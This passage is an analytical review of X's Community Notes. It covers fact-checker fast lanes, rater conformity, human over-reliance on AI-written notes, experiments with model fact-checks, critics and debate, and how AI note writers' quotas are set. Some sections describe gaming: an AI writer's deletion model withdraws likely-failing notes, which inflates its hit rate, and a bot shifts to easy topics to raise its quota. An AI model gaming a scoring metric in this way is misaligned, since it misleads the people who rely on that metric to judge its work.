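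The EFCSN would keep notes but add a "fast lane" in which platforms would automatically approve notes by certified fact-checkers, or at least give them priority. Fact-checkers could also verify volunteers' notes so that urgent ones could skip the vote. Platforms would give fact-checkers early access to flags and proposed notes, to warn them which rumours are about to spread.

In the example of 1,000 notes, suppose fact-checkers reviewed some of the hidden notes and approved 200 accurate ones and 5 false ones. X would then display 308 accurate notes and 9 false ones. Readers would see nearly three times as many accurate notes, and the accuracy rate would rise slightly, to 97.2%. If accuracy and coverage were the only criteria, the case for the fast lane would be strong.

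A fast lane depends on fact-checkers agreeing about what is true. Mündges asks why anyone should wait for a vote "when the facts are clear", but the professionals in Renault and colleagues' test often disagreed with one another. A fast lane would work best for claims with an official answer, such as polling hours, and worst for the unclear claims that make up much of politics.

Some of Mündges's evidence is weaker than it looks. He compares the 900 notes that became visible in the first six months of Meta's US programme with the roughly 35 million Facebook posts that Meta labelled in the European Union over a similar period. But the two figures cover different regions, and the 35 million is not a count of separate checks, because Meta can attach one fact-check to every copy of a claim. Fact-checkers also have a stake in the outcome, since the same proposals ask platforms to pay them fairly.

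His claim that volunteers already rely on professionals is better supported. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) sorted the links in 664,000 English notes and found that at least 5% of the notes cited a fact-checking organisation. The share was 7% among notes rated Helpful and only 1% among those rated Not Helpful. This doesn't prove that the links led to the Helpful ratings, because fact-checkers tend to publish on claims that can be settled. But if platforms stop paying for fact-checks, both volunteers and models will have fewer to cite.

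X argues that agreement is what makes people believe a note. Responding to CCDH's count, Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, said that the high bar keeps notes effective and maintains trust across perspectives, and that thousands of notes on elections and politics had cleared it that year (Digital Rights Monitor, 2024). Even an accurate note may do little good if half its audience dismisses it.

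One finding from Borenstein and colleagues fits this reply better than it fits the fact-checkers' case. Raters were more likely to praise the sources of notes that cited fact-checkers, but also more likely to call those sources missing or unreliable. Evidently some people see a link to a fact-checker as a reason for distrust. A fast lane would show them more such notes without approval from anyone on their side.

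According to Borenstein and colleagues, an experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues found that readers of all political beliefs trusted community notes more than simple warning flags. People usually cite this experiment as evidence that cross-party approval earns trust, but it doesn't settle the question, because only the notes explained what was wrong with the post. Readers preferred the notes even to a flag saying that other social media users had checked the post, so the explanation alone may have earned their trust. A better test would show people the same note and vary only who had approved it.

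de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*, reach a less partisan conclusion from a year of X's public data. The features that make notes transparent and credible also limit them on harmful and polarising subjects. On that view, no adjustment to the threshold will fix the problem, because a lower bar admits more accurate notes and more partisan ones together.

Agreement is also a poor guide to truth when the raters aren't independent. Meta's Oversight Board points out that notes assume a diverse and independent set of contributors will judge in good faith, and that their consensus approximates accuracy. It advises Meta not to use notes in countries with a history of coordinated disinformation networks. A fast lane might be safer than a vote in those countries, provided that independent fact-checkers can still work there.

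A platform could run both systems with separate labels, one for notes that volunteers agreed on and another for notes that a named organisation vouches for. Readers who distrust fact-checkers could discount the second kind and still trust the first. This would make X somewhat more complicated, and some readers would probably confuse the labels, but at least the vote would no longer be used to judge both helpfulness and accuracy.

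### Whether rewarding agreement makes raters conform

Since September 2022, X has raised a contributor's Rating Impact score when their rating matches a note's final status and lowered the score when it doesn't. Contributors' ratings also help determine that status, and newcomers need a minimum score before they can write notes. A contributor who expects an accurate note to fail therefore has a reason to vote against it or not rate it.

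Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, tested whether people respond to this incentive. They ran the scoring formula week by week on the public ratings from June 2022 to May 2023, and compared raters' viewpoints before and after October 1, 2022. They call the larger cluster of raters the majority and the smaller one the minority.

The minority's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and its members' average distance from the centre fell from 0.522 to 0.413. Newcomers might have caused this, so Alimohammadi and colleagues also followed 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change. They measured how strongly each person's ratings correlated with how well a note's slant matched their viewpoint. The correlation fell from 0.792 to 0.525, so ratings had become harder to predict from politics.

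Minority raters also gave a smaller share of their ratings to controversial notes after the change. Between the 12 weeks before it and the 12 weeks after, that share fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. The chance that a post would get a Helpful note roughly doubled for controversial topics (from 6.1% to 12.6%) but roughly tripled for other topics (from 6.2% to 19.9%).

We would expect this pattern if raters were conforming, but it isn't proof, and Alimohammadi and colleagues call the comparison of topics descriptive. Twitter relaxed its definition of Helpful around the same time. It also made notes visible to everyone in the US in early October 2022, within days of the cutoff, which changed who took part and what they rated. Musk bought the company later that month.

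The correlation may also have fallen because the formula became less accurate. Its error in predicting the next week's ratings rose by 76% after the change. If it was describing everyone less well, viewpoint would predict ratings less well even if nobody had changed their behaviour. A rater who really did become less partisan, as designers of a bridging system hope, would also look exactly like one who was hiding an unpopular opinion.

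Alimohammadi and colleagues also work out what conformity would do if it did occur. In their model, a rater reports a mixture of a private opinion and the expected verdict:

report = ρ × private opinion + (1 − ρ) × expected verdict

Here ρ is the weight on the rater's own opinion, between 0 and 1. Suppose a rater thinks a note is Helpful (1) but expects it to end up Not Helpful (0). With ρ at 0.8, the report is 0.8, which is closest to Helpful. With ρ at 0.4, it is 0.4, which is closest to Somewhat Helpful. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that the scoring formula recovers a note's true helpfulness when ρ is 1 and enough people rate, and that conformity biases the result, most of all on controversial notes. The result about controversial notes follows from their assumption that people conform more on such notes, which is plausible but can't be established by the proof.

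They propose judging raters by consistency instead of agreement. The program would predict each rating with the usual formula, measure how much a person's actual ratings vary around the predictions, and weight that person by one divided by the variance. A rater with a variance of 0.05 would count four times as much as one with 0.20. Someone who regularly disagrees with the majority would keep full influence as long as the disagreement is predictable.

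On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this method reduced the median error in predicting the following week's ratings by 28%, and the mean error by 5.7%. Nobody checked the notes, so these results don't show that the notes became more accurate. The method could also give extra weight to raters who never read the note, because automated accounts and people who always vote by party are very predictable. The viewpoint term would absorb much of that partisanship, but X would still need a way to recognise people who are consistent because they check the facts.

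## When the people judging rely on the model

A model writes a note explaining that a county emptied some torn ballot envelopes before throwing them away, and links to a statement from the county. One rater opens the statement and finds the sentence that supports the note. Another asks Grok, which confirms the note. A third marks the note Helpful because it looks well researched. All three ratings look the same in X's data, but if the note had misreported the statement, the rater who opened it would have been by far the most likely to notice.

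*Over-reliance* means accepting a model's output without the checking that would have caught its errors. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, distinguish it from trust, a person's willingness to rely on a system. Trust is justified when it matches the system's track record. A rater who accepts a model's summary of vaccine research but checks its account of last night's vote count is using it sensibly, because there is far less published evidence on the count than on vaccines.

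Over-reliance also differs from laziness. Someone who skims every note, whoever wrote it, will miss errors, but would miss just as many without the model's help. When the model is wrong, an over-reliant person does worse with its help than without it. An experiment can detect this by comparing people who had the help with people who didn't.

A person who expects the model to be right gains little from checking it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, cites research that explains over-reliance as this rational trade-off. But people also defer to the model when they have doubts. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study of 77 people who worked with a model that researchers had seeded with plausible falsehoods. The most reliant users pasted whole paragraphs from it, skipped reading the task, and accepted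 false statements even after hesitating over them.

### How a model takes the place of checking

A draft that looks complete can discourage people from checking it. Warren and colleagues showed 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, with two evidence documents that opened on the same screen. Among people who saw only the verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened every document. Among those who also got a written explanation, only 55–57% did. On X, readers have to follow a link to see the evidence, and in earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed such links only 10–28% of the time. This may be why raters praise the sources of model-written notes more often than those of human-written notes but call both kinds incorrect about equally often.

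Wrong text can also be persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters in text conversations about UK policy. The AI moved people's agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale, although the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare. Conversations with more checkable claims persuaded people more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

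A note has much less room for this. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, while X limits notes to 280 characters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters they had coached. But it still moved opinions by nearly ten points compared with a neutral chat, and a short message is no easier to check than a long one if the reader doesn't open the source. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive, so X's purple label may not make raters more cautious.

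Raters may also ask a model about a note that a model wrote. Wack and Warren put the median wait for a public reply from Grok at 59 seconds. However, the Community Writer also drafts its notes with Grok, and a version of Grok has already screened them, so a rater who asks Grok may get a second opinion from much the same source as the first.

Consulting a different assistant would give raters a more independent check. Renault, Mosleh and Rand studied 1.67 million requests to fact-check posts on X in *@Grok Is This True?* (2026). When Grok and Perplexity, another AI assistant, had both rated a post, their ratings agreed 52.6% of the time and flatly contradicted each other 13.6% of the time. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. If raters have the same habits, Republicans and Democrats would often consult different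 models, which would make it harder for one model's mistake to pass as agreement across viewpoints.

Neither assistant is a safe substitute for reading the source. On 100 posts, both assistants' replies on X agreed with human fact-checkers less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. The versions of Grok that Renault and colleagues used through its API agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. It is unknown how many raters consult a model, because a rating records the verdict and the ticked reasons but not how the rater arrived at them.

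Some human writers show that they rely on a model by citing it. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of human notes (about 35 of 1,332) cited Grok, compared with 0.4% of the notes by their own AI writer. This count misses anyone who pasted an answer without crediting it, and it may include notes on posts that were about Grok. Raters also see a copied answer as a human-written note, without the AI label.

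Singh and colleagues give an example from July 2025 in which somebody posted that Grok had searched everything Donald Trump had said or written and found no use of the word "cenigma". One proposed note replied that, according to Grok, he had used it, and linked to a Grok conversation. The post and the note relied on opposite answers from the same model. Another volunteer linked to what they said was a video of Trump using the word, which a rater could watch.

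### Experiments with model fact-checks

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each, half of them true, that other people had written to be hard to verify. They split the crowdworkers into five groups of 16 and gave each group a different kind of help, using ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and paragraphs from Wikipedia. The table sorts the claims by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation gave the right answer.

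| Help with each claim | People's accuracy when ChatGPT was right | People's accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Across all the claims, people were right 74% of the time with ChatGPT's explanations and 73% with passages, and they took one minute per claim with explanations instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have noticed a problem, which fits over-reliance rather than laziness.

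ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims. At the rates in the table, people are more accurate on average with explanations than with passages once the model is right more than about 70% of the time. If the model were right 95% of the time, people would score 84% with explanations and 78% with passages. Relying on models therefore helps more as they improve, even if most people still believe each remaining error.

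In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023, later published in PNAS), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues found that fact-checks from the same generation of model didn't make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and measured *discernment*, the share of true headlines a person believed minus the share of false ones. Discernment was 4.5 points lower when ChatGPT's fact-checks appeared under the headlines, a difference that chance could explain. Fact-checks by people raised it by 18 points.

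ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines and gave uncertain answers on the other two. Of the 20 true ones, it confirmed three, called four false and gave uncertain answers on 13. People's belief in the four true headlines it called false fell by 12.8 points. Their belief in the two false headlines with uncertain answers rose by 9.1 points, so an uncertain answer can still mislead people. Another group was asked whether they would share the headlines. ChatGPT's fact-checks made them 11.1 points more willing to share the true headlines it had confirmed, but also 9.8 points more willing to share the false ones with uncertain answers.

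Part of this result no longer holds for newer systems. In a survey experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks from models improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. One likely reason is that current assistants can look up recent news. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded to it differently, which didn't happen with Perplexity.

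*CANDY* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese misinformation, also found that people did better with a model than alone or with web search. On items from after 2023, the model alone was right 71% of the time. People who used it scored between 74% and 83%, depending on their group, and between 77% and 87% when they could also search the web. They evidently corrected some of its mistakes. But good average accuracy can hide the damage done by wrong explanations, as it did in Si and colleagues' experiment.

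Warren and colleagues measured that damage separately. Their participants could either use the AI's verdict or ask for more research, and they used the verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. These figures may understate the problem on X, because participants had good reason to be suspicious. The verdicts came from a mid-sized open model, Qwen2.5-14B, and half of them were wrong by design. People who trusted the AI more also followed it more (r = 0.43) and used the evidence less (r = −0.29). A writer whose notes are nearly always right would be trusted more and so probably checked less.

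### Why ten raters can miss the same error

Individual mistakes matter less when several people judge the same note, provided they don't all make the same ones. Suppose a false note goes to ten raters, each of whom spots the error 40% of the time. If they work independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. If they instead all follow one assistant that misses the error 30% of the time, each rater spots it 70% of the time instead of 40%, but the whole panel misses it 30% of the time, fifty times as often as before.

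This assumes that a single objection blocks the note, whereas X displays many notes that some raters marked Not Helpful. The advantage of independent raters shrinks as the number of objections needed goes up:

| Objections needed to block the note | False note passes: ten independent raters | False note passes: five independent, five follow the assistant | False note passes: all ten follow the assistant |
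|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 30% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 10.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 20.5% | 30% |
| 4 | 38.2% | 27.4% | 30% |

X sets no fixed number of objections that will stop a note, but the scoring formula allows a rough estimate. With a baseline of 0.17, raters of neutral leniency and the illustrative penalty of 5, and leaving viewpoint aside, a note with ten ratings needs eight Helpful ones to reach 0.40, so three objections would stop it. Independent raters still do better when stopping a note takes three objections, but by much less than in the comparison of 0.6% with 30%.

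If four objections are needed, the mixed panel does best because the assistant supplies five whenever it is right, and the independent raters catch some of what it misses. So the argument supports having some raters work without an assistant, but it doesn't justify keeping assistants away from all raters.

The 0.6% is too low for human raters, because they read the same news and share many of the same mistaken beliefs. The 30% is probably too low for the assistant as well. A note from the Community Writer has already passed several automatic checks, so the errors left in it are ones that models tend to miss. Suppose those checks catch 70 of 100 false drafts. A separate assistant that is equally good but has unrelated weaknesses would miss nine of the remaining 30, while one with exactly the same weaknesses would miss all 30.

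People and models struggle with somewhat different cases. Jain and colleagues had a fact-checking model and paid raters judge 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The model was right 87.7% of the time, and the raters' majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the raters' fell only to 71.3%. Letting the raters decide those 280 by themselves and the model decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

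*Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise argues for combining separate human and AI judgements instead of showing people the AI's advice. It draws partly on the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, in which ChatGPT judged only 52% of headlines correctly, counting "unsure" as wrong. Seeing such inaccurate advice can make a person's judgement less accurate, whereas an AI judgement that is kept separate can be given less weight.

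### Source-checking tools, critics and debates

Li and colleagues suggested AI tools to help raters check a note's claims, but conceded that such tools could make the same mistakes as the models that write the notes.

The evidence best supports showing raters relevant passages and leaving the verdict to them. Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of assistance on the sentences where their model was least confident. Raters relied too much on the model when they saw its labels, explanations or confidence scores. Showing them only search results and quotations helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. If the model's share of the work was unchanged, the raters' accuracy on their 280 sentences must have risen from 71% to about 85%.

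*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) had similar findings. Participants who checked AI-generated answers against retrieved passages did about as well as people with the full document, and finished faster. Those who got a model's explanation were also fast, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate, especially when the answers were long.

Passages can mislead by omission, though. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of claims, and people did worse on the rest. A tool that reads only the note's own links could show that a quotation is genuine, but it wouldn't reveal a better source that the model had missed, so a new search based on the post's claim would be safer. The choice of sources may matter more than the choice of model. Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated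 Evidence Can Help* reports that leading models did poorly on fine-grained verdicts even with reasoning and web search, but did better with curated evidence.

The benefit may not last either. As Jain and colleagues' raters gained practice, quotations and search results stopped helping them, and help that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. Many of X's raters have far more practice than newly hired crowdworkers, so X would have to test such a tool on its own volunteers.

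A model critic goes further by pointing out possible flaws in the note, which gives a rater specific things to check. The evidence is mixed. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, a model built to find faults in other models' output, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than it did alone. Warren and colleagues tested explanations of why the AI was uncertain. With these, participants used the AI's wrong verdicts 32.1% of the time, compared with 39.5% with ordinary explanations, but the difference could be due to chance.

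Reading a model's reasoning can expose its mistakes. When people who had only ChatGPT's explanation rejected a wrong one, 40.7% of the reasons they gave were that it contradicted itself. One explanation called a claim false and then listed facts that proved it true. Better models will contradict themselves less often, so raters will have fewer clues when the conclusion is wrong.

A critic can also mislead raters. If it misses the drafting model's error, raters who would otherwise have checked the note may be reassured by the lack of an objection. Raters may also reject an accurate note because the critic objects to it, much as participants stopped believing true headlines that ChatGPT had called false.

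Li and colleagues also propose a debate, in which one model attacks a note, another defends it, and the rater decides which model is right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this on disputed claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2% among judges with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% among sceptics. The uneven gain matters because a bridging algorithm displays a note only if both sides approve it, so one side's rejection can be enough to block a false note. Debate might therefore do more to block false notes about vaccines than to get accurate ones displayed.

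Si and colleagues' explanations for and against each claim amount to a debate with one turn per side. They raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where it was right. Since ChatGPT was right on most claims, overall accuracy fell. One false claim was that Joe Torre, the former manager of the New York Yankees, ranked third in career wins. He ranks fifth, but ChatGPT supported the claim by stating that he was third, and some participants believed it.

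Style can sway the judges of longer debates too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had two models argue over which suspect was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote one side's speeches to add length, jargon, logical fallacies, or repeated emphasis on information introduced early. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side accused the real culprit.

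This is probably more than ordinary debates would show, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself. The experiment shows that an opponent's chance to reply isn't enough to cancel out a misleading style, but not that people would judge better without a debate, because it compared debates only with other debates.

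Debate offers the least protection when both models make the same mistake. In Si and colleagues' study, ChatGPT was instructed to argue opposite sides, but some of its paired explanations gave the same answer, and participants often took this as settling the matter. That is reasonable if the model couldn't find an argument for a false claim, but it misleads them if both explanations repeat the same mistake. Using models from different developers would reduce this risk, although both could still find the same inaccurate article.

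X could protect the independence of ratings by asking raters for a verdict before showing them any of these aids. Warren and colleagues call this technique *cognitive forcing*, and Jain and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces over-reliance. Raters could then revise their verdicts after seeing the aid. X could score the note on the original ratings and ask for more ratings whenever many people changed their minds. Comparing the original and revised ratings on notes with known errors would also show whether the aid helps. But each rater would have to consider the note twice, and most notes already get too few ratings.

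## Rating time as the limit on the system

When people write the notes, rating them probably takes more time in total than writing them. Purnell assumes that a person needs about an hour to research and write a note, and a minute and a half to rate one. Volunteers wrote about 11 notes for every one that became Helpful, and those 11 received 908 ratings. Each displayed note therefore took roughly 11 hours of writing and 23 hours of rating. The hour is a guess, but even at two hours a note, the top of Purnell's range, writing would take no longer than rating. If a model writes the notes, people still have to spend the time rating them.

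Miller and colleagues found that 54% of notes with the status Needs More Ratings have fewer than the necessary ten ratings, so more ratings could help them. The other 46% already have enough ratings but no verdict, and more ratings alone may not help them.

X is short of ratings on the notes where they could still change the outcome. Purnell's data contain about 33.6 million ratings and 423,915 notes, an average of 79 ratings per note, which would be enough for every note if the ratings were spread evenly. But volunteers choose what to rate, and they may never see a note on an obscure post. Meanwhile, notes that X already displays keep collecting ratings.

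### What a displayed note costs raters

Notes by AI writers received 304 ratings for each one that became Helpful, about a third of the 908 for human notes. The ratio was lower because AI notes were twice as likely to become Helpful and each received fewer ratings (about 55 on average, compared with 81).

The lower number of ratings per note doesn't clearly mean that fewer ratings are needed to settle a note's status. A note under a very popular post may collect hundreds of ratings after its status is settled, and all of them count towards the 908. AI writers' choice of flagged posts also explains part of the threefold advantage.

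Purnell also estimates that raters spent about 6,900 hours on AI notes that they marked "not needed", often because the post was a joke or an opinion. The estimate assumes that each of the 277,282 ratings took a minute and a half. At 30 seconds each, the total falls to 2,300 hours.

The same calculation for human notes gives about 119,000 hours, because they received far more ratings. Unnecessary notes therefore take up raters' time across the whole programme, and AI writers added little to that time in those seven months. Not all of the time was wasted, since raters have to reject unnecessary notes to keep them from the public. But AI notes are taking up more of raters' time. Notes from all AI writers together received 5.1% of ratings in Purnell's data, while those from the Community Writer alone received 22% in June 2026.

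### Would the unrated notes have succeeded?

Purnell counts 7,040 AI notes that too few people had rated and projects that 6,193 of them would have become Helpful with enough ratings. That would have roughly doubled the number of AI notes on display, from 5,673 to 11,866.

The projection applies each writer's verdict success rate. That rate excludes notes that a filter in X's scoring system keeps at Needs More Ratings because raters split along political lines. Purnell excluded these notes from the count of 7,040. The full tables from the R Street Institute (2026) show 22,499 AI notes at Needs More Ratings, so the filter must account for about 15,500 of them.

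A note that gets enough ratings can therefore end in three ways, and the projection considers only the first two:

| AI notes that were not short of ratings | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 5,673 | 26% |
| Not Helpful | 718 | 3% |
| Held back because raters were divided | 15,459 | 71% |

If the 7,040 notes split in the same proportions, only about 1,830 more would become Helpful. The share of AI notes on display would rise from 18.0% to 23.8%, instead of the 37.7% that Purnell projects. Li and Bakker's field study gives a similar estimate. In that study, 18.7% of notes with at least ten ratings were Helpful, as were 27.9% of those with at least 30. At those rates, the 7,040 notes would add between 1,300 and 2,000 Helpful notes.

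Even the lower estimate assumes that unrated notes resemble rated ones. Unrated notes might do better, since notes on obscure posts may attract less partisan opposition. But Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, found a reason to expect worse. They studied 2,250 posts about vaccines from January 2024 to June 2025, each with at least one proposed note. They showed the posts without the notes to 382 Americans, who rated how believable each claim was and how hard it would be to check.

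Writers proposed about as many notes on hard claims as on easy ones, but raters were less willing to judge the notes on hard claims. The leading note on a post received about 6.5 fewer ratings for each step up the five-point difficulty scale, or about 25 fewer on the hardest claims than on the easiest. A Helpful note appeared on 5.0% of the posts judged hardest to check, compared with 9.3% of the easiest. The harder claims were also more believable, so the notes that raters neglected were often on the posts most likely to mislead people.

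Wack and colleagues attribute this to raters avoiding effort. Their evidence fits that account, but some notes may lack ratings because they weren't displayed. Displayed notes keep gaining ratings, so notes on easy claims may have more ratings because more of them were displayed. The difficulty scores are also rough, since only two people judged each post and they often disagreed.

Notes on hard claims were also slightly weaker. They cited fewer sources, and raters more often said the notes missed key points. However, the share of Helpful ratings fell by less than one percentage point per step, a drop that chance could explain. More ratings would probably get some of these notes displayed, but these results don't support a success rate close to 88%.

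### How X rations submissions

X limits how much of raters' time AI writers can take up by controlling which of them may submit notes, which posts they can retrieve and how many notes they may write each day.

A new AI writer must first pass an automatic test on its latest 50 notes, which raters don't see. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, so at most two can fail. At least 98% must pass an abuse check, so at most one can fail. The notes must also meet the ClaimOpinion thresholds. Of 65 accounts that began the test, 32 published notes, and 19 of those were still active when Miller and colleagues counted. Most of the other 33 either submitted too few test notes or passed but never published, rather than failing the test.

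An AI writer that passes can use only the smallest of four feeds. It gets the others by showing that raters approve of its notes:

| Feed | Posts per day | Share of all posts with a Helpful human note that the feed contains | What a writer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 24.3% | A pass in the entry test |
| Large | 2,308 | 52.5% | 100 notes, a hit rate of at least 5%, and no more than 10% Not Helpful |
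| XL | 6,489 | 70.3% | The same |
| XXL | 24,389 | 73.4% | The same, and at least 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes in 90 days |

The largest feed has 57 times as many posts as the smallest, but only three times as many with a human-written note that was rated Helpful. A post picked at random from the smallest feed is therefore about 19 times as likely to have such a note. A writer that chose posts indiscriminately would waste much more of raters' time in the largest feed, which is a good reason to make writers earn access to it.

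The daily quota depends on the *hit rate*, which subtracts Not Helpful notes from Helpful ones and divides by all the notes counted:

hit rate = (Helpful − Not Helpful) ÷ (Helpful + Not Helpful + undecided)

With 50 Helpful, 10 Not Helpful and 140 undecided notes, the hit rate is (50 − 10) ÷ 200 = 20%, which allows the maximum of 500 notes a day. With 30 Helpful, 10 Not Helpful and 160 undecided notes, it is (30 − 10) ÷ 200 = 10%, which allows 50 notes a day.

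| Helpful | Not Helpful | Undecided | Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 140 | 20% | 500 |
| 40 | 10 | 150 | 15% | 200 |
| 30 | 10 | 160 | 10% | 50 |
| 20 | 10 | 170 | 5% | 15 |

Under the rule, a writer with 50 Helpful notes in 200 gets a quota ten times as large as one with 30. A writer also can't exceed five times its average daily output over the past 30 days, so one that has averaged eight notes a day can write no more than 40 that day. If eight of the last ten verdicts on a writer's notes were Not Helpful, X cuts it to two notes a day.

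X calculates the hit rate over the last 14 days and over the last 100 notes, and uses the higher result. The 14-day version ignores undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so writers aren't punished for covering obscure posts.

By the same measure, human notes have an average hit rate of 1.4% (10.4% Helpful minus 9.0% Not Helpful). An AI writer with that record could write only about five notes a day and would stay on the smallest feed.

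### Deleting notes before raters finish

The Community Writer also saves rating time by withdrawing notes that seem likely to fail. Its Deletion Model checks for new ratings every 60 seconds and estimates whether the note will become Helpful. It uses the number of people who chose each rating and the reasons they ticked, with raters sorted into three groups by viewpoint. It can delete a note after three or four ratings if it is very confident the note will fail, and it requires less confidence from the fifth rating on.

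Early ratings can be unrepresentative. Suppose a note corrects a claim that conservatives like, and each conservative rater has an 80% chance of rejecting it. If the first three raters are all conservatives, the chance that all three reject it is 0.8³, or about 51%. The Deletion Model receives the raters' viewpoints, so it can detect that all three came from one side. But deletion may still be the right prediction and save rating time, because a note that one side rejects is unlikely to become Helpful even if it is accurate.

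In June 2026, the Community Writer supplied 52% of Helpful notes while using 22% of ratings. Everyone else supplied 48% with the other 78%, so the Community Writer used about a quarter as many ratings per Helpful note. Its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to become Helpful, but more of the advantage came from each note drawing only about 40% as many ratings. Deletion explains some of that difference, though nobody has measured how much.

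Miller and colleagues also report that a rating on one of the Community Writer's notes had a 29% chance of contributing to a Helpful note, compared with 17% for notes by top writers. Ratings that arrive after a note is displayed count as useful in this measure but as a burden in the comparison of 52% with 22%. The Community Writer does better on both measures, so the saving in rating time is more likely to be real. Still, about seven in ten ratings of its notes went to ones that never became Helpful.

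Deletion also protects a writer's quota. A deleted note still counts in the total, but X doesn't subtract it the way it subtracts a Not Helpful note. If the writer with 30 Helpful, 10 Not Helpful and 160 undecided notes had deleted the 10 Not Helpful notes before they got a verdict, its hit rate would be 30 ÷ 200 = 15%, and it could write 200 notes a day instead of 50. Early deletions may save raters time at first and then leave them with four times as many notes from the same writer.

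### The pull towards easy subjects

A writer's hit rate depends on how readily raters agree about its subjects as well as on how good its notes are. In Purnell's data, 22.2% of AI notes on celebrities and entertainment became Helpful, compared with 13.2% of those on war and conflict. Suppose each of three AI writers covers a single subject with the average success for that subject, and 2.3% of each writer's notes are Not Helpful, the average for all AI notes:

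| Subject | Helpful | Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities and entertainment | 22.2% | 19.9% | 494 |
| Politics | 15.8% | 13.5% | 155 |
| War and conflict | 13.2% | 10.9% | 77 |

The real quotas would differ somewhat, because the share of Not Helpful notes varies by subject and X leaves out some notes with few ratings. That exception doesn't help a political writer much, because a note that 50 people rated and disagreed about still counts fully against its writer.

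Because a bot's daily limit depends on its hit rate, a developer may change the topics it covers. The bot built to fact-check the 2026 midterms, for example, turned to health topics partly to raise its output. This need not reduce its work on elections. If it wrote only about elections, with a hit rate of 6%, it could write 22 notes a day. If half its notes were on easier subjects with a hit rate of 24%, its overall rate would be 15%, and it could write 200 a day, including 100 on elections.

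But the easy notes would also use raters' time. At the average of 55 ratings per AI note, 100 easy notes a day would draw about 5,500 ratings. A developer who wants only to maximise output has no reason to write the election notes.

X could weaken this incentive by comparing a writer's hit rate with the average for the subjects it covers. This seems feasible, since Miller and colleagues used Grok to sort posts into ten topics for their analysis. X would then have to accept more notes that fail the vote, which would take up more rating time. That may be worthwhile if an extra correction about an election matters more than one about a celebrity.

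Purnell instead recommends sending raters first to notes by writers with high verdict success rates. According to Miller and colleagues, X already gives top writers priority in the notifications that ask people to rate notes, contrary to Purnell's statement that X's queue ignores a writer's record. To qualify, a writer needs a lifetime hit rate of at least 4% and at least ten more Helpful than Not Helpful notes. Only 3.5% of active human writers qualify. Extending this priority would probably raise the number of displayed notes, but it would also strengthen the pull toward easy subjects, because writers on those subjects would get more raters as well as a larger quota.

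Wack and colleagues would instead direct raters toward hard claims by giving them more credit for judging those claims. They would also send plausible claims that attract few ratings to professional fact-checkers. X would first have to identify the hard claims, and the extra credit might encourage people to rate notes on them without checking. But this approach addresses the notes that raters neglect, which routing by past success could leave with even fewer ratings.

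More attention won't get a note onto every false post. The Straits Times reports that Elon Musk, who has 241.5 million followers, promoted at least four false claims about the midterms, and none of the posts carried a note.

### Screening near-duplicates

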